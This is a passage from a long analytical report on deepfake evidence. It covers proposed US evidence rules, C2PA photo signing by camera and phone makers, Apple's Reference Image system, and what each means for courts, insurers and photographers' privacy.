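The committee has repeatedly chosen to wait. e-Discovery Team's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (2024) criticised it for dismissing nearly every technical and legal expert who had proposed a change. In May 2026, after receiving the survey results, the committee again decided not to publish Rule 901(c) for comment. Furman's report explains that few courts had yet dealt with deepfakes, and that the committee would keep a draft ready in case that changed.

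The delay matters because federal rules take years to change. Capra calculated that if the committee had published the draft in May 2026, it could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, a draft published in 2027 could not take effect until December 2029. Capra had suggested publishing the draft at once and withdrawing it if few deepfakes appeared during the comment period.

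Instead the committee planned a symposium of litigators and technology specialists, according to Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*. It met in Boston on 15 October. The participants were to consider whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary at all, and how to make them workable, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. (LCJ is Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers.)

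Staff from OpenAI and Meta spoke at the meeting. Both companies warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish what is genuine, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). If OpenAI is right about detection, courts will have to rely more on where a file came from, which makes signatures more valuable. An honest opponent will also find it harder to pass the first step of the draft.

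Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules because of worries about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Rule 901(c) was still an unpublished working draft. The committee that oversees all the federal rules next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

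### A duty on lawyers

Some states and provinces have moved faster. Louisiana's Act 250, passed in 2025, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it to a court. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaches this duty by offering it without saying so. In Ontario, a committee has drafted civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text ready in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

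Louisiana's law is the closest courts have come to a liability shift. It puts some of the risk on the lawyer, who stands between a possible forger and the court, as the card networks did with shops. The lawyer can ask the driver for the original file, look at her phone and question her about the morning of the accident. If the photo carries a valid signature, the lawyer can check it in seconds and keep the result as proof of diligence.

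Louisiana's law can make lawyers value signed photos without getting many people to take them. A lawyer meets the client only after the accident, when it is too late to give her a phone that signs photos. A shop, by contrast, could buy a chip terminal before the next attempt at card fraud.

Organisations that expect lawsuits, such as police forces, landlords and car-hire firms, are different because they take pictures partly in case of a dispute and choose their own cameras. A landlord who photographs each flat before a tenant moves in might sensibly buy a signing camera or use a signing app. The case for doing so will be stronger once opponents challenge photos more often than the survey suggests they do now.

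### If a missing signature became suspicious

As signing spreads, lawyers may start to argue that a genuine photo would have had a signature. The strength of that argument depends on how many genuine photos arrive in court with one. Write *π* for the share of disputed photos that are fake and *s* for the share of genuine photos that still have a valid signature. If forgers never have one, the chance that an unsigned photo is fake is

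*π* / (*π* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *s*))

Suppose that one disputed photo in ten is fake. If 10% of genuine photos have signatures, an unsigned photo has an 11% chance of being fake, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that the photo is fake. The chance rises to 18% if 50% of genuine photos have signatures, and to 53% if 90% do. At 53%, a lawyer could claim to have passed the first step of draft Rule 901(c) on the missing signature alone.

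Even if nine phones in ten signed every picture, far fewer than 90% of genuine photos would reach court with their signatures. If messaging apps and editing programs removed four in ten signatures, only 54% of genuine photos would still be signed, and an unsigned photo would have a 19% chance of being fake.

An average also hides differences between people. If the driver's phone is too old to sign anything, *s* is zero for her, and the missing signature leaves the chance unchanged at one in ten. A missing signature counts against someone only if their phone would have signed the picture.

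Courts that forgot this would most hurt people with old phones, such as a tenant who photographs mould with a second-hand handset. They would also hurt people whose evidence is a screenshot of threatening messages, which doesn't come from a camera, or a video received through an app that strips signatures. These people would often face better-equipped opponents. A landlord with a signing camera could produce a verified photo of a clean wall, taken before the mould grew, while the tenant would have to explain why her photo had no signature. Brinsa expects that when a file can't be authenticated on its own, whoever holds its history will win.

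Yew also worries that if people come to expect proof that every video is real, or proof that it is fake, judges may shift the burden of proof from one side to the other without anyone having decided they should. In a criminal trial, prosecutors with signed body-camera footage could gain an advantage over a defendant with a friend's unsigned video, but a defendant could also attack an unsigned video from the victim.

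Draft Rule 901(c) offers some protection for unsigned photos, because its first step excludes broad accusations of fabrication and almost every photo lacks a signature. That protection would weaken as signing became normal. The committee could add to the official note that a missing signature is not evidence of fabrication unless the opponent shows that this particular device, with its settings at the time, would have signed the picture, and that nothing would have removed the signature on the way to court. The tenant would then not have to explain that her phone cannot sign photos.

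## Camera makers and phone makers that adopted the C2PA standard

Whether a device signs a photo depends on its maker, its model and sometimes whether the owner has bought a licence. As of December 2026, several Leica cameras include signing, many Sony owners can add it for $24.99 a year, and Nikon owners cannot get it. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign ordinary photos automatically, while Samsung's phones attach a record only to photos edited with AI.

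| Maker | Devices | Signs unedited photos? | What the owner must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P (2023) and several others | Yes | Nothing to buy |
| Sony | Ten models, for news organisations from 2023 and everyone from December 2026 | Yes | Buy and install a yearly licence |
| Nikon | Z6III (August 2025); Nikon suspended the service a week later | Yes, while it ran | Register and request a certificate |
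| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II (May 2026) | Yes | Pay for activation; for news organisations |
| Google | Pixel 10 phones (2025) | Yes, if saved as JPEGs | Nothing; it is on by default |
| Samsung | Galaxy S25 (2025) and later phones | No, only AI edits | Nothing; it is automatic for AI edits |

### Cameras for newsrooms

Leica, a German maker of expensive cameras, was the first to adopt C2PA. It built in a dedicated chip, so anyone who bought the camera could sign photos, according to The Phoblographer. Other makers added signing through firmware, the software inside the camera, which let them upgrade cameras people already owned and decide who could turn signing on.

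Sony began field trials of its photo authentication service with news organisations in 2023, and the service later came into regular use in reporting and at international sports events. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony opened it to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. Once the owner has installed the licence, the camera signs still photos automatically. The owner can then upload a photo to get a web page showing that a Sony camera took it, when, and how it was edited. A free plan allows about one of these pages a month, and $7.99 a month buys 30 credits for them. Signed video is still available only to news organisations.

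Insurers have little reason to pay for such a licence. In the earlier illustration, a claimant with signed photos saved the insurer about $7. If one customer in ten makes a claim each year, the insurer saves 70 cents per customer a year, against $24.99 for the licence. A landlord who photographs 50 flats a year before new tenants move in would pay 50 cents a flat, which might be worthwhile if even one tenant disputes the damage.

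Canon took longer to add C2PA signing, which it promised when it launched the EOS R1 and R5 Mark II in July 2024. A year later, Canon's *EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II* (2025) listed signing as a new firmware feature for registered news agencies only. Canon's American branch then withdrew the feature and said its appearance in the notes was "not intended", according to RedShark News' *Canon adds C2PA compliance, rolls out firmware for nine cameras*.

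Canon's paid service began in May 2026 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, after tests with the news agency Reuters. Canon (2026) warns that the camera takes the date and time from its own clock, which may be wrong. An insurer checking whether damage happened before a policy began would therefore need the trusted time-stamp that Canon's system can add. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but have not released anything that uses it.

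### Nikon's failure in 2025

Nikon joined C2PA in 2021. On 27 August 2025 it released firmware that let owners of the Z6III request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera. Nikon described the service as a beta, but any owner could sign up.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, had two Z6IIIs and put a certificate on only one. With the other, he took a raw (unprocessed) photo of a graphic he had made in Photoshop, which read "Hacked by Horshack!" He moved the memory card to the certified camera and turned on multiple exposure, a mode that blends two shots into one picture. The camera let him choose that photo as the first shot. He took the second with the lens cap on, so it added nothing.

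The certified camera signed a multiple exposure whose entire content came from another device, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). Horshack did this without breaking the cryptography. Nikon could have prevented it by not signing multiple exposures, or by having the camera reject unsigned files when making them.

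A few weeks later, Horshack converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw format, inserted it into a genuine raw file, and got the certified camera to sign it in the same way. The signed picture was an exact copy of the AI image, not a photo of a screen.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and stopped issuing new certificates. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud, which deleted the certificate, so a forger could keep signing by leaving the camera offline. Later that month, Nikon therefore revoked every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

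A revocation works only if the software checking the photo looks for it. The available tools did not do so by default, so Horshack's fakes still passed. The fakes failed when he forced the tools to check for revocation, and he asked the developers of one widely available tool to make this the default. Other checking sites also kept accepting the fakes, according to heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. More than a year later, the service had still not returned.

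### What revocation does to honest photos

Nikon told owners that the credentials on their existing photos "cannot be used as proof of provenance". An owner's photo of a dented door would still be accurate, but anyone relying on it would have to treat it as unsigned, and the owner could not sign it again.

Trusted time-stamps can limit the damage from revocation. They let a checker confirm that a device signed a photo while its certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since been revoked, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative. If a thief steals a signing key on a known date, photos time-stamped before the theft can still be trusted.

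Time-stamps could not separate genuine photos from fakes on the Z6III because the flaw was in the firmware from the first day. A genuine photo stamped on 1 September would look the same to a checker as a forgery stamped that afternoon.

This is a particular risk for courts, because a photo might have a valid signature on the day of the accident but not by the trial years later. This would matter most if nobody could find the photographer and the lawyer had planned to rely on a written certificate.

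### The conformance programme

C2PA introduced its conformance programme in 2025, around the time of Nikon's release. In the standard's early years, checkers relied on an interim trust list. The list's managers froze it on 1 January 2026, so a maker that wants certificates for a new product now has to go through the programme to get onto C2PA's own trust list.

C2PA's conformance programme covers the products that sign files, the tools that check them and the authorities that issue certificates, according to *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (C2PA, 2026). An insurer could search the public list of products that have passed to find out whether it includes a claimant's phone model. The claimant's phone may still have a lower assurance level than the highest its model can reach, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*.

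Including the checking tools was useful after the Nikon failure, as long as C2PA makes sure that they look for revoked certificates. The programme is weaker at finding flaws in cameras. In its first phase, makers declared their own compliance, because auditing was complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). A maker that had overlooked a multiple-exposure flaw could have made that declaration in good faith. Young and colleagues recommended that outside testers keep attacking C2PA products to find weaknesses, and that C2PA update its trust lists after incidents.

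### Google's Pixel 10

The Pixel 10 was the first phone to reach C2PA's higher assurance level. Its camera app signs every JPEG photo by default, at no charge. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how it works.

The phone creates each signing key inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip that strongly resists key extraction. Before Google's certification authority issues a certificate, the phone has to prove that it is genuine, that it started up with an approved version of Android, and that the request comes from the real camera app. It also reports how recent its security updates are. Google does not require an account for this and says it keeps no log of internet addresses that could link a certificate to a person.

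The phone uses each key and certificate for only one photo, so 1,000 photos need 1,000 certificates. If it reused a key, anyone could compare the public keys on two photos and see that they came from the same phone. They could then link a photo the phone's owner posted under her own name to one she posted anonymously.

This protection probably makes it harder to deal with a dishonest owner. If someone signed 50 fakes with one Pixel and an insurer discovered one, the key used to sign that fake would not link it to the other 49. Google could revoke that fake's certificate, but might be unable to identify the rest.

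The Pixel 10 can also time-stamp photos offline, for example at a roadside without reception. It uses a secure clock that the owner cannot change and sets it from a trusted source whenever the phone is online. The clock runs only while the phone stays on, so a flat battery would interrupt it.

Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that all of this depends on an intact, up-to-date app and operating system, which is where Buchanan's attack succeeded.

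### Samsung's phones

Samsung adopted C2PA with the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, but the phone left ordinary photos unsigned and attached a record when the owner used one of Samsung's AI editing tools. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) criticised this because it gives forgers a reason to delete the record and leaves honest photographers without one to show. The article also blamed the Content Authenticity Initiative for shifting its marketing towards identifying AI images.

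Google's Pixel 10 helps people distinguish pictures that have proof of how they were made from pictures that don't, instead of labeling only AI images. Google chose this approach because of research on what it calls the implied truth effect. When only AI images have labels, people wrongly assume that unlabeled pictures are real.

Samsung does not seem to have changed its approach. *Samsung could let you turn off the AI watermark* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, November 2026) still described its credentials as a feature for AI-edited images. The article also reported unfinished code for a setting that would let owners turn off the visible AI label. The phone would warn owners who did so that they were responsible for obeying any labelling laws.

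### How many new devices sign photos

Google does not publish its Pixel sales, and the camera makers do not publish sales by model, so any estimate of how many devices sign photos depends on assumptions. If people buy 1.2 billion phones a year, 12 million of them are Pixels, and two thirds of those Pixels sign photos by default, then 8 million of the phones sold each year, or about 0.7%, sign by default. If Google sold twice as many Pixels and all of them signed by default, the share would still be only 2%. The estimate leaves out the iPhone 18 Pro, which signs only in a separate camera mode.

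This estimate assumes that 9 million cameras are sold each year, including 50,000 Leicas that sign photos and 1 million Sonys that support signing. If 5% of the Sony buyers pay for the licence, about 100,000 of the new cameras, or roughly 1%, will sign photos. If all of them paid, the share would be about 12%. Either way, cameras hardly affect the combined figure for cameras and phones, because phones outsell cameras by more than a hundred to one.

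The share among devices already in use is lower still. About 10 million signing Pixels since 2025 would be 0.2% of the perhaps 5 billion smartphones in use. In the earlier illustration, signing saved the insurer almost nothing even at a 10% share.

### Why the makers adopted it

News agencies had the most influence on the camera makers. Reuters worked with Canon, and Agence France-Presse tested image signing on a prototype Nikon camera (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*). Nikon said its service was mainly for media organisations and creators who need others to trust their work.

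A news agency, unlike an insurer, both chooses the cameras and checks the pictures, so it can benefit from signing without waiting for anyone else.

Leica's reasons are less clear. It sells expensive cameras in small numbers, so it could probably afford an extra chip and use the feature to stand out from its rivals. Competition may have influenced Google too, since Lynch and Hanna pointed out that only Android apps could reach the higher assurance level at the time. The main reason they gave, though, was that people find it hard to tell AI-generated pictures from others.

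After a question session with four Samsung managers in February 2026, Hollister (2026) concluded in *AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung’s selling tickets* that the company felt little urgency about protecting people from deepfakes.

Sony, Canon, Nikon and Google did not name insurers, banks or courts as customers when they presented these products. Canon said it was exploring government, healthcare and research as its next markets, but did not say whether government included police forces or courts. Sony suggests that photographers share their reports with clients and on social media. Young and colleagues listed fraud prevention among the uses of authentication technology, but as a general benefit to organisations. An insurer could have privately asked a maker for signing, though there is no public evidence that one did.

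### California's law from 2028

The strongest pressure on phone makers now comes from California's AB 853, which covers any device that records photos, video or sound, including phones and voice recorders. The state enacted the law in October 2025, after the Pixel 10 and the Z6III update came out, so it was probably not the main reason for either.

*California AB 853* (2025) requires manufacturers to give users the option of a hidden disclosure in each file that names the manufacturer and the device, with its version number, and gives the date and time. Manufacturers must also embed the disclosure by default, so most people would have it unless they turned it off, even if Young and colleagues were right to doubt that people would routinely choose such an option.

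The law applies to devices that a manufacturer "first produced for sale in the state" from 1 January 2028, which could exempt a model introduced in 2027 for as long as it stays on sale. The National Law Review reads the rule more broadly, as covering any device produced for sale from that date.

It is also unclear whether the disclosure must be signed. The law defines digital signatures and forbids large online platforms to knowingly remove them, but its section on cameras does not mention them. That section only requires manufacturers to follow widely adopted specifications, as far as technically feasible. C2PA is the obvious choice, but a manufacturer might argue that ordinary metadata, which phones already write and anyone can edit, is enough. Nobody can test that argument in court until the section takes effect.

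Only the state's attorney general and city or county lawyers can seek the penalty, so an insurer that paid a claim based on a fake photo or video could not use the law to collect it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If courts counted only one violation per day, a manufacturer that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is very little for a large phone company.

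Even so, this law could do more than any insurer's discount. Suppose manufacturers choose C2PA and sell the same phones everywhere, and people replace their phones every four years. If half of the phones sold in 2028 signed photos by default, and all of them did from 2029, the share of phones in use that sign photos would be 12.5% at the end of 2028, 37.5% at the end of 2029 and 87.5% at the end of 2031. That is close to the 90% at which signing clearly helped the insurer in the illustration. These figures would be too high if many people turned signing off or kept their phones longer.

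### After the photo leaves the phone

A signature helps the driver only if it reaches the insurer with the photo. Newspapers have a similar problem because they routinely crop pictures, correct exposure and add captions, as Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out. To keep a photo's history intact, the editing program has to add its own signed record of each change.

Google Photos shows how a JPEG was captured and edited if the file already has Content Credentials. According to Google, it shows "Media captured with a camera" for an unedited Pixel 10 photo and lists later edits in the same place.

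People can also remove records on purpose. Gangwar and AssembleDebug describe this as easy, but it helps a forger only when the record reveals an AI edit.

Sony's web reports avoid part of the problem because the driver could send the insurer a link to the report, which remains available even if a messaging app compresses her copy of the photo. The insurer would then have to open the report and depend on Sony to keep the page online.

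From 1 January 2027, California's law also requires large online platforms to detect provenance records that follow a widely adopted standard, show users whether a picture has one, and let them inspect it. Platforms must not knowingly strip the records or digital signatures, as far as that is technically feasible. The rule protects information about the device and the file's authenticity, but not information that could identify a particular user.

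A platform that keeps the record but compresses the picture may still break the match between them. A platform can comply with the inspection rule by letting users download a version with the record attached. If the platform supplied the original file of, for example, a passer-by's picture of the collision, an investigator could check the signature even though the picture in the feed had been altered.

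The rule covers social media sites, file-sharing services, search engines and messaging services that let someone send to more than 100 people at once, if they have over 2 million users a month. It does not cover an insurer's own claims page.

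## Apple's Reference Image and the privacy objection to signed photos

Apple began signing photos in September 2026 with its own system, Apple Reference Image, for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max. It did not adopt C2PA, partly because it thought C2PA's records could endanger photographers. Some people who share that concern had campaigned for cameras that sign photos long before Apple made one. Insurers have the opposite concern, because fraud investigators want to know who took a photo and where.

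### How the phone makes a Reference Image

Apple (2026) explained the design in a post by its security and camera engineers. The owner has to choose Reference mode before taking the photo. The phone then restarts the image sensor in a special state. In that state, the sensor signs the pixels immediately after capturing them, and its own software cannot change them. The operating system receives the pixels already signed, so an attacker who controls it can't substitute another picture without invalidating the signature.

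According to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, each sensor creates its own key pair at the factory and never releases the private key. Zoom and focal length data come from outside the sensor, so the phone's security chip signs them separately.

The signed bundle, which Apple calls a digital negative, can't be viewed as an ordinary picture until software works out the full colour of each pixel, corrects for the lens and compresses the result. Apple did not want the phone to do this work, because attackers can take over a phone's software. If the owner chooses to "develop" the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data they process. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the servers check that both signatures are valid, that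 the sensor and the security chip belong to the same iPhone, and that approved software is handling the photo. They then produce a JPEG and add Apple's own signature.

That signature combines RSA-3072, an established method, with ML-DSA-87, a newer one designed to withstand quantum computers. A forger would have to break both, which matters for a photo that a court may examine ten years later.

Apple also dates the photo in an unusual way. About every 15 minutes on average, the phone gets a signed token from Apple's time-stamp service and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels. Nobody could have had the token before Apple issued it, so the photo must be newer than the token. After capture, the phone gets another time-stamp, which shows that the photo existed by then.

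Suppose the driver's phone collects a token at 9:02, she photographs the dent at 9:10, and the later stamp arrives at 9:11. Anyone can see that she took the photo between 9:02 and 9:11. If she has no reception from 9:02 until 10:30, that window grows to almost an hour and a half. The trusted time-stamp that C2PA products can add shows only the latest time the photo could have been taken, so it can't rule out that someone took it a year earlier.

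### Why Apple did not use C2PA

Apple's main complaint is that C2PA cameras sign an image only after software has processed it, which gives an attacker a chance to swap or alter it first. Buchanan's attack on an Android phone supports this criticism. Horshack's trick with the Nikon camera would also fail against a signing sensor, because the picture he loaded from a memory card never passed through the certified camera's sensor.

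Apple also objects to C2PA's chain of edits, in which each program adds its own signed record. If a picture went through a camera, two editing programs and a newspaper's publishing system, a viewer has to trust all four products and can't tell if one of them recorded its changes falsely. Instead of a chain, Apple gives the owner an ordinary photo, which she can edit, and a Reference Image, which she can't. A viewer compares the two side by side.

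Apple's third complaint is that C2PA can tie a picture to a particular device or person. This is truer of some products than of the standard itself. C2PA's certificates normally identify a phone model, and Google's Pixel 10 uses each certificate only once so that nobody can use it to link two photos. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to give signers anything from a pseudonym to full anonymity. Apple's remark that earlier systems take the time from the operating system also doesn't apply to the Pixel 10, which has a secure clock.

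### What the viewer sees and what the photographer reveals

Apple's Photos app shows the Reference Image next to the owner's edited version. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came*, which relied on the privacy notice in a test version of iOS 27, other Apple devices can check a shared image themselves without telling Apple which picture someone is looking at. The viewer learns what the sensor recorded and roughly when, but not the photographer's name or location, or which other pictures came from the same phone.

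Apple's servers receive more. According to the summary of the same notice in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), the phone sends them the raw image, the sensor's signatures, the time period and the sensor's unique hardware identifiers. Apple itself receives sensor data, a hash and the result of the check, but not the raw photo.

An owner might also reveal hardware identifiers and uncropped footage by mistake. According to the notice, this could happen when sharing a picture with the "All Photos Data" option or copying undeveloped photos over a cable. The anonymity protects an owner who shares only the finished Reference Image. Apple may have changed these details between the test version and the release.

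The privacy objection to signed photos is that a signature might identify the photographer, let strangers connect her photos to one another, or lead people to disbelieve those who don't sign. Apple's design addresses some of these harms better than others.

### Identifying the photographer

According to the World Privacy Forum, a C2PA record can contain the make and model of the camera, the time of each change, precise geographic data and details about the creator. Companies that build C2PA products can add their own kinds of statement. An optional extension lets people or organisations attach a verified identity. Some creators want their names permanently attached to their work so that nobody can use it without credit, while others do not want to be identified at all.

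In its specifications, C2PA asks that products let people choose what information to include, and it allows people to redact some of it. The Forum found that some types of statement cannot be redacted and that a company could ignore the privacy guidance. It also noted that C2PA, in its own study of possible harms, concedes that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. In the same study, C2PA acknowledges that governments might abuse the system and that its use could contribute to human rights violations.

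The Forum finished its research in mid-2025, before the Pixel 10 came out, and did not review C2PA's conformance programme. Its findings therefore concern what the standard permits more than what today's phones do. But someone who films a police beating needs to know that her phone won't identify her, and the standard can't guarantee that because it leaves the matter to each manufacturer.

Gregory works at WITNESS, a group that helps people film human rights abuses. About fifteen years ago, he and his colleagues began building tools for verified photos and video with the Guardian Project, after governments and others had dismissed genuine footage from places such as Syria as fake. A signature can help groups like WITNESS defend footage against denial, but if the proof depends on the filmer's name or location, the people she filmed may find her. Paquin gives a similar example of a photographer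 who wants to hide from a hostile government but show that she works for a news agency.

Gregory credits Apple with separating trust in the image from the photographer's identity. Reference Image does not require a location, and every finished picture carries the same Apple signature. An opponent who obtains a picture learns little from its signature except that the photographer used one of two iPhone models.

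The pixels can still identify her, for example by showing the view from her window or her reflection in a car. Before publishing, she would normally crop or blur such details, along with the faces of witnesses, but they remain in the Reference Image. She must therefore either publish the edited picture without Apple's proof or publish the proof with the faces in it. The chain of edits that Apple rejected would help her here, because in C2PA an editing program can record that someone blurred part of a signed photo.

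### Tracking one person across photos

Computers can easily read and compare signatures. The World Privacy Forum points out that any system that supports C2PA, from small open-source tools to large content delivery networks, can collect C2PA records. If a phone used the same certificate for many photos, the certificate would therefore link them all.

One of Apple's core requirements is to avoid "even implicit public association between different photos taken by the same sensor", as quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). The sensor's own signature stays in the negative and viewers see only Apple's, so comparing two signatures doesn't reveal whether the same phone took both photos. Google's single-use certificates provide much the same protection.

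The word "public" limits Apple's promise. Apple can revoke one Reference Image or all the images from one sensor, so its system must be able to connect a photo to its sensor, at least during a revocation. This lets Apple cancel all the fakes from one sensor together, whereas a dishonest Pixel owner's other fakes may be impossible to find. But a government that forced Apple to use the same connection might learn that one phone took twenty anonymous pictures, and then ask Apple who bought the phone. Apple says it can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer. How well that protects a photographer against a court order depends on what data Apple's servers keep.

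Revocation could also leak information. If twelve pictures posted by an unnamed account and one posted under a woman's name all lost their approval on the same day, observers might suspect that one camera took them all.

### Doubting people who do not sign

The World Privacy Forum found that systems that use C2PA data to judge trust can rate a file lower when the data is missing, although C2PA's own explainer advises against this. Apple's design cannot remove this harm, because it doesn't help people who don't own a new phone.

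In 2014 WITNESS was arguing for a "proof mode" on every camera, but Reference Image works on only two phones, and only through the main camera. It was not available in China at launch, and people in the European Union could view Reference Images but not take them, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). Apple presented it as a tool for photographs, though the earlier privacy notice mentioned video, and people often need video to record an abuse. The owner must also have chosen the mode beforehand, and someone who starts filming as a policeman raises his baton may not have time.

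For now, the feature is narrow and few photos have a signature, so a missing one is very weak evidence of a fake. That protects people who don't use the feature. Even an iPhone 18 Pro owner can explain that she used the normal camera.

This harm grows as signing spreads, mostly for people who still can't sign. A default setting would help owners who forget to choose a mode, but not someone with an old phone. Efforts to reduce the three harms can conflict, because the most effective way to keep non-signers from standing out is to keep signing rare.

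### Relying on Apple's servers

According to InfoQ, developers discussing the design online objected that its promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Photographers have to trust that the servers do not keep their pictures, and viewers have to trust that the servers did not alter them.

Apple invites outside experts to inspect the software that develops the negatives. This gives them more to check than a promise would, but the software can still have flaws. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a security researcher describes finding a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute, a kind of error that can let an attacker reach files outside a program's intended folder. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. It shows that the servers can be vulnerable to attack, though the article, published in July before Reference Image launched, does not show that anyone could read or forge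 a Reference Image.

Apple (2026) has also published a report by the accountants Ernst & Young on its controls over the system that sets up these servers. The period they examined ended on 30 April 2026, more than four months before the new camera mode came out.

Apple's servers give each image a confidence score based on whether the data look like the output of a genuine Apple sensor, and Gregory reports that a private AI model does the scoring. If one camera's pictures drift too far from what Apple expects, Apple can revoke all of them, including those it has already approved. Gregory accepts that publishing the model would help attackers. But an honest owner with a damaged sensor could lose the proof for her photos and have no way to examine the reason. If 5 million phones used the mode and one sensor in a million was wrongly rejected, five owners would lose their proof, and one of them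 might need it for a trial.

The score is also unlikely to catch someone who photographs a screen, because the data would still come from a genuine sensor. Gregory notes that Apple doesn't say in its technical account whether its fraud analysis checks for this, though specialist capture apps have done so for some time.

### A second system beside the open standard

Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned of a "walled-off authentication silo". Leica, Sony, Canon and Google had all chosen C2PA, so an insurer could hope to check every signed photo with one program, but with Apple's separate system it would need at least two.

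Apple (2026) said in its launch announcement that other companies' apps could display Reference Images on iPhones, iPads and Macs. An adjuster with an iPad could use such an app. A claims department that processes photos automatically on Windows computers would need Apple, or someone else, to provide a checker for its systems. The signature methods are public, so such a checker is technically possible if Apple publishes the image format and its verification key.

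The extra software may cost an insurer little. The more serious problem is that having two systems makes coordination harder. In the earlier illustration, signing became useful to an insurer only when most customers' phones did it in a form the insurer could check. If half of those phones used Apple's system and half used C2PA, an insurer that supported only one would again have to treat photos from half its honest customers as unsigned.

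California's law may bring the two systems closer, because from 2028 new capture devices must record the device and the time by default. Reference Image would probably not comply, because it is off by default and designed to reveal little about the device. Apple may have to add C2PA records to its ordinary photos or argue that normal metadata satisfies the law. If it adds them, every iPhone photo could carry an open record, and a few could also carry Apple's stronger proof.

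### The dented door again

Suppose the driver's policy began on 1 October. On 14 October she photographs the dent in Reference mode, develops the image and sends it to her insurer, which can check it. The table lists the questions a claims handler would ask.

| Question | What the Reference Image shows |
|---|---|
| Has anyone edited the picture? | No, if the signature is valid |
| Did a real camera record it? | Yes, unless someone defeated the sensor's protections |
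| When did the phone take it? | Between 9:02 and 9:11 on 14 October |
| Did the camera see a car or a screen? | It cannot rule out a screen |
| Where was the car? | Only what the background reveals |
| Is it her car? | Only if the number plate is visible |
| Who took the photo? | Nothing |
| When and how did the dent happen? | Only that it existed by 9:11 |
| Has this phone supplied photos for other claims? | Nothing |

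The signed time lets an insurer catch anyone who sends in a photo taken before the policy started. It doesn't show whether a dent in a new photo is old or, as iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) points out, whether the scene was staged.

If the driver had also taken a Reference Image of the undamaged door on 3 October, the two photos would show that the dent appeared between 3 and 14 October, as long as both show the same door. An insurer could ask for such photos when it sells the policy. However, someone with an older dent could photograph a screen showing a picture of the door from before the damage, so the insurer might prefer to use managed capture on both occasions.

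### What fraud investigators lose

Claims staff want to link a photo to a place, a phone and a claimant. Capture apps are built to do this. For example, *Lens Documentation*, the manual for a photo kit that companies can put in their own apps, tells developers to request the phone's location so the app can check where a photo was taken. According to Gregory, Apple left location out because it can be inaccurate and can expose the photographer.

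Losing the photographer's name matters least, because the insurer already knows who is making the claim, and it would not matter if a passenger took the picture. It matters more that insurers cannot link photos taken by the same phone. A gang could use one phone to photograph 40 staged dents for 40 claims of $3,000 each. If every signature contained a fixed device number, insurers that pooled their records could notice that one phone was behind all $120,000 of claims. With Reference Images, they would see 40 valid signatures and no connection between them. Apple could not easily help by revoking the sensor, since all 40 photos would be accurate records of real dents.

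A device number would not prove fraud either, since a repair shop might photograph 40 customers' cars with one phone in a month. Investigators would have to find out whether the repeated use of a phone was innocent, as they do now when Verisk's database shows the same service provider in many claims. Recording the device numbers that exposed the gang would also let anyone who obtained the insurers' records trace every honest customer's photos.

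The driver could instead identify her phone only to the insurer. She could tell the insurer where the accident happened, let it examine her phone, or give it the digital negative, which contains the device's own signatures. She would have to act quickly, because once she develops a negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless she recovers it. It is unclear whether an insurer could check the negative without Apple's help.

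Paquin's example of a photographer who proves which agency she works for without revealing her name suggests a less intrusive method. A phone could prove to an insurer that all the photos in a claim came from the same device, or that the device had not supplied photos for any other claim with that insurer, without creating a number that other companies could recognise. This would give investigators much of what they need, though a gang could still spread its claims across several insurers.

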